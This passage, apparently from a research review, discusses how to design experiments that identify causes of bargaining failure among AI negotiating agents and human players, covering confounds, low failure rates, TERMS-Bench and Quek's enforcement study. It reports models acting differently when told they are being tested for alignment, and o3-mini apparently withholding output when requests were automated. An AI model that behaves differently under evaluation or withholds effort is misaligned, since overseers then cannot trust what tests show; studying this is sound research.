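o3-mini answered 95 percent of requests when it also made its own, yet its output fell by two-thirds when the program automated the requests. Yadav and colleagues interpret this as withholding. But the change may also have sent the agents more requests than they could handle well, in which case the test measured something other than willingness to help.

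One remedy is to give the comparison group everything except the feature under test. In Ali's first experiment, the proposer saw both the number of groups that would gain from each plan and a reminder that it needed three votes. Deals that benefited everyone rose from 1 to 37 out of 60, but the reminder could have caused the increase. In the second experiment, which produced the rise from 6 to 31, both versions of the proposer got the reminder. This still doesn't show that the proposer thought about the votes, since it could have picked any plan marked with a three.

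Some games also have several equilibria, so a change in wording could move agents from one to another without affecting any cause of conflict. With the same payoffs, the demand game has one equilibrium with no breakdowns and another in which one negotiation in nine breaks down. An announcement that agreements are binding might lead both agents to expect an even split, which would reduce breakdowns even if neither agent doubted the other's word. Researchers could check for this by announcing enforcement in negotiations where neither agent could break a deal. If breakdowns fall there too, some of the announcement's effect comes from something other than making promises credible.

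### When there is little to diagnose

When agents already agree nearly every time, removing a cause of conflict can reduce the failure rate only slightly. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' haggling experiment, no more than 2.5 percent of the untrained agents' negotiations failed in any condition. An experiment would need about 2,300 negotiations per arm to detect a fall from 2 percent to 1 percent.

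Researchers can make failure more common by allowing fewer rounds or narrowing the bargaining range, but the harder negotiation may fail for different reasons than the easier one. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, partly addresses this problem with settings that let researchers distinguish an agent's response to time pressure from its response to an easier or harder range of prices. It also treats a failure to agree as a separate outcome, not as a very bad price.

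### Agents that know they are being tested

A model may fight less in an experiment because the prompt sounds like a safety test. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, September 2026) asked 20 models from 13 developers to play a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios covered every combination of high or low chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Each model rated each scenario ten times without any mention of testing and ten times after the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", for a total of 12,800 ratings.

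The added sentence cut the average rating from 20.72 to 7.29, and all 20 models became less willing to start a war. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's average fell from 26.83 to 0.06, so there is almost no willingness left for a further experiment to explain in that model.

The sentence also changed which facts most affected the models' ratings. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 models in the ordinary version, but on only eight with the sentence. Civilian deaths had the largest effect on the other 12. This was mainly because success and domestic support had less effect on the ratings, rather than because civilian deaths had more effect on every model. The effect of economic cost, measured relative to how much each model's ratings varied, fell from 0.29 to 0.08.

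An experiment could misidentify the cause of conflict if agents think they are in an alignment test. Charging them the full cost of conflict may then appear to have little effect, even though it would change their behavior at work. If the instructions in one arm happen to sound more like a safety test, researchers could also mistake the effect of the wording for the effect of the treatment.

Chupilkin's models rated hypothetical wars and did not negotiate, and few real prompts would mention alignment so directly. The results show that the models reacted to the sentence, but not that they were trying to deceive anyone. Still, a careful experiment would repeat its main comparisons with and without such a cue, and would give the agents the same instructions and tools they have in ordinary work.

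### How far published experiments go

The closest published design is Quek's experiment with Harvard students, which crossed hidden and known costs of fighting with enforced and unenforced agreements. Pairs of students fought this often in the first ten rounds:

| | Enforced | Unenforced |
|---|---|---|
| Costs known | 17% | 63% |
| Costs hidden | 23% | 55% |

Enforcement reduced fighting whether or not the costs were hidden. Hiding the costs seemed to increase fighting slightly with enforcement and reduce it slightly without. Neither difference was statistically significant, but each cell had fewer than 100 disputes. When the enforcement rule switched after round 5, fighting rose from 22 to 67 percent among students who lost enforcement and fell from 63 to 25 percent among those who gained it.

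The players' behavior during the game also fits a commitment problem. When agreements were unenforced and the game reached its second stage, the stronger player went back on the first offer 93 percent of the time. The weaker players seem to have expected this, since 89 percent of the wars without enforcement began in the first stage, before power shifted. Checking this behavior helps distinguish between explanations that predict the same overall rate of fighting.

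Other experiments with people combine an indivisible prize with one other factor. Kimbrough and his coauthors varied whether payments for the prize were binding. In another experiment, they varied whether the players could agree to a binding coin toss and how unequal their strength was. Neither experiment hid the players' costs.

Experiments with language models cross many conditions, but mostly not these causes. Liang and Xu combined two levels of demand, two choices of who makes the first offer and four settings for patience, and ran 15 negotiations per model in each of the 16 combinations. Their buyers always had private information, and no version let either side break a contract. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) used bargaining games that vary what players know about each other, whether they can send messages, how much is at stake and how much players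 lose by delaying. It did not vary enforcement or divisibility.

Tewolde and colleagues tested each way of supporting cooperation in four games with six models. Their results show which remedies work but not why a particular negotiation fails. Wyse and colleagues varied the type of contract and how much the agents depended on each other. Some contracts let an agent promise its partner up to 20 of its own points. But both agents could see the whole board, so the experiment did not vary private information. Chupilkin's earlier game of attack and restraint changed one feature at a time, so it can't show how those features interact.

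No published experiment, with people or with AI agents, appears to test every combination of the three causes. Quek's game would need only two changes to do so. The first is to add a version in which one player gets the whole prize. The second is to draw each player's cost at random from the range in the instructions, instead of giving everyone a cost of 2. Hidden costs could then cause fights even with enforcement, because the best demands would be 6 and 7, and a rational opponent would reject 6 in 20 percent of cases and 7 in 40 percent.
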